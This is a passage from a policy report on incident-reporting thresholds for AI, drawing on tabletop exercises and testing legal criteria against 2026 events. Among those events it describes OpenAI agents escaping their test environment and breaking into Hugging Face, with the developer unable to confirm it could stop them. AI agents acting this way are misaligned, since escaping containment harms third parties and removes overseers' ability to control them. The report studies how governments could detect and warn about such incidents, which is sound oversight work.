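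The strangest results are the decisions to escalate chatbot-related psychological harm and to discard military targeting. The figure of 560,000 counts users who showed possible signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. Reports of deaths justify an investigation, and regulators should compare their findings, but an emergency call between governments would add little.

The military case would have been the most severe of the ten. Press reports alleged that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target and that many civilians died. The Israeli military disputes how the reports describe its systems. Gomez and colleagues discard the case under a military exclusion, although their written criteria do not exclude any field. They suggest referring such cases to another body instead of dropping them.

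It may still be right to exclude this case from a duty to warn, because the use was deliberate and a notice from Israel would not have helped other states contain anything. But the same exclusion would also cover an accidental cross-border strike, which may need a warning within minutes.

### Exercises with officials and experts

Exercises can test how people decide when information arrives late, which a desk study can't. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional model called FlowGPT. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable open model appeared with few safeguards.

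The officials struggled to say when a growing number of attacks stopped being a routine problem and became a national crisis. Without an agreed threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on the developer's account of the risks. Acting against a company the state had funded meant admitting a failure. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries.

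*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise, each designed for ten to 16 players, who advised the US president on a massive cyberattack. About a week of game time passed before the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Until then, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system. A trigger limited to confirmed AI incidents would have been useless during that week.

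Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreements about biological emergencies when they ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The participants' advice depended partly on where they placed the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

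A missing definition can have the same effect as a missing threshold. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had after the development of "artificial general intelligence", which depended on what each player meant by the term. American and Chinese officials could likewise mean different things by "SI incident".

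The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a discussion, not an exercise, among 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. The experts found that some definitions leave out near misses, others produce too many reports, and many organisations have never tested their response plans. One suggestion was to require reports of severe incidents and keep a voluntary channel for near misses, much like the division between formal notifications and informal alerts.

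The exercises are good evidence that officials lack thresholds, but weaker evidence that thresholds would help, because the designers don't seem to have compared teams with and without them. They could make this comparison with little extra effort by giving half the teams a draft trigger and measuring how soon each team decides to warn another government and how often that decision is right.

### Four tests applied to three events of 2026

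The table applies four tests to real incidents: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, the framework of Gomez and colleagues, and a bare "national security event" test, which is the narrower wording in press accounts of Bessent's proposal. The answers are this report's own interpretations, except for the California official's view of the Hugging Face case.

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Gomez and colleagues | "National security event" |
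|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July | Arguable: depends on the damage to property and the testing exemption | No, according to a California official, though the deception trigger may apply | Escalate: OpenAI could not confirm that it was able to stop every agent | Unclear: the main victim was a private company |
| Discovery of weaknesses in widely used encryption | No: no known harm | No: no known injury or deception | Alert or discard: depends on whether a discovery counts as a near miss | Yes: the NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to act |
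| Artex attack on the European Commission, October | Probably not: no reported injury or irreversible disruption | No: no reported injury or catastrophic damage | Probably escalate: attacks with the same tool did harm in several countries | Unclear: the attack hit a governing institution, but mainly disrupted personnel systems |

Neither law clearly covers any of the three events. The framework covers more, but partly for the wrong reason: it would escalate the payroll failures in Brussels because its criterion on spread is easy to meet. It also might not have produced a warning about the Hugging Face incident until July. In May, OpenAI could have stopped the escaping agents by ending their training run, so the condition on control arguably did not yet apply.

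The national security test is clearest on encryption, where both laws fail. But the government that would have to give the warning also decides whether the test is met, and two governments could disagree in good faith about the other events. The broader wording, "could affect national security", would probably cover all three events, along with a great many minor ones.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a way to make the test easier to check. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an event that weakened any of those claims. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, it would have had to report the escape in May. But most of the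 agents behind the July break-in ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. To cover such incidents, developers would also need to write a case before using a model internally.
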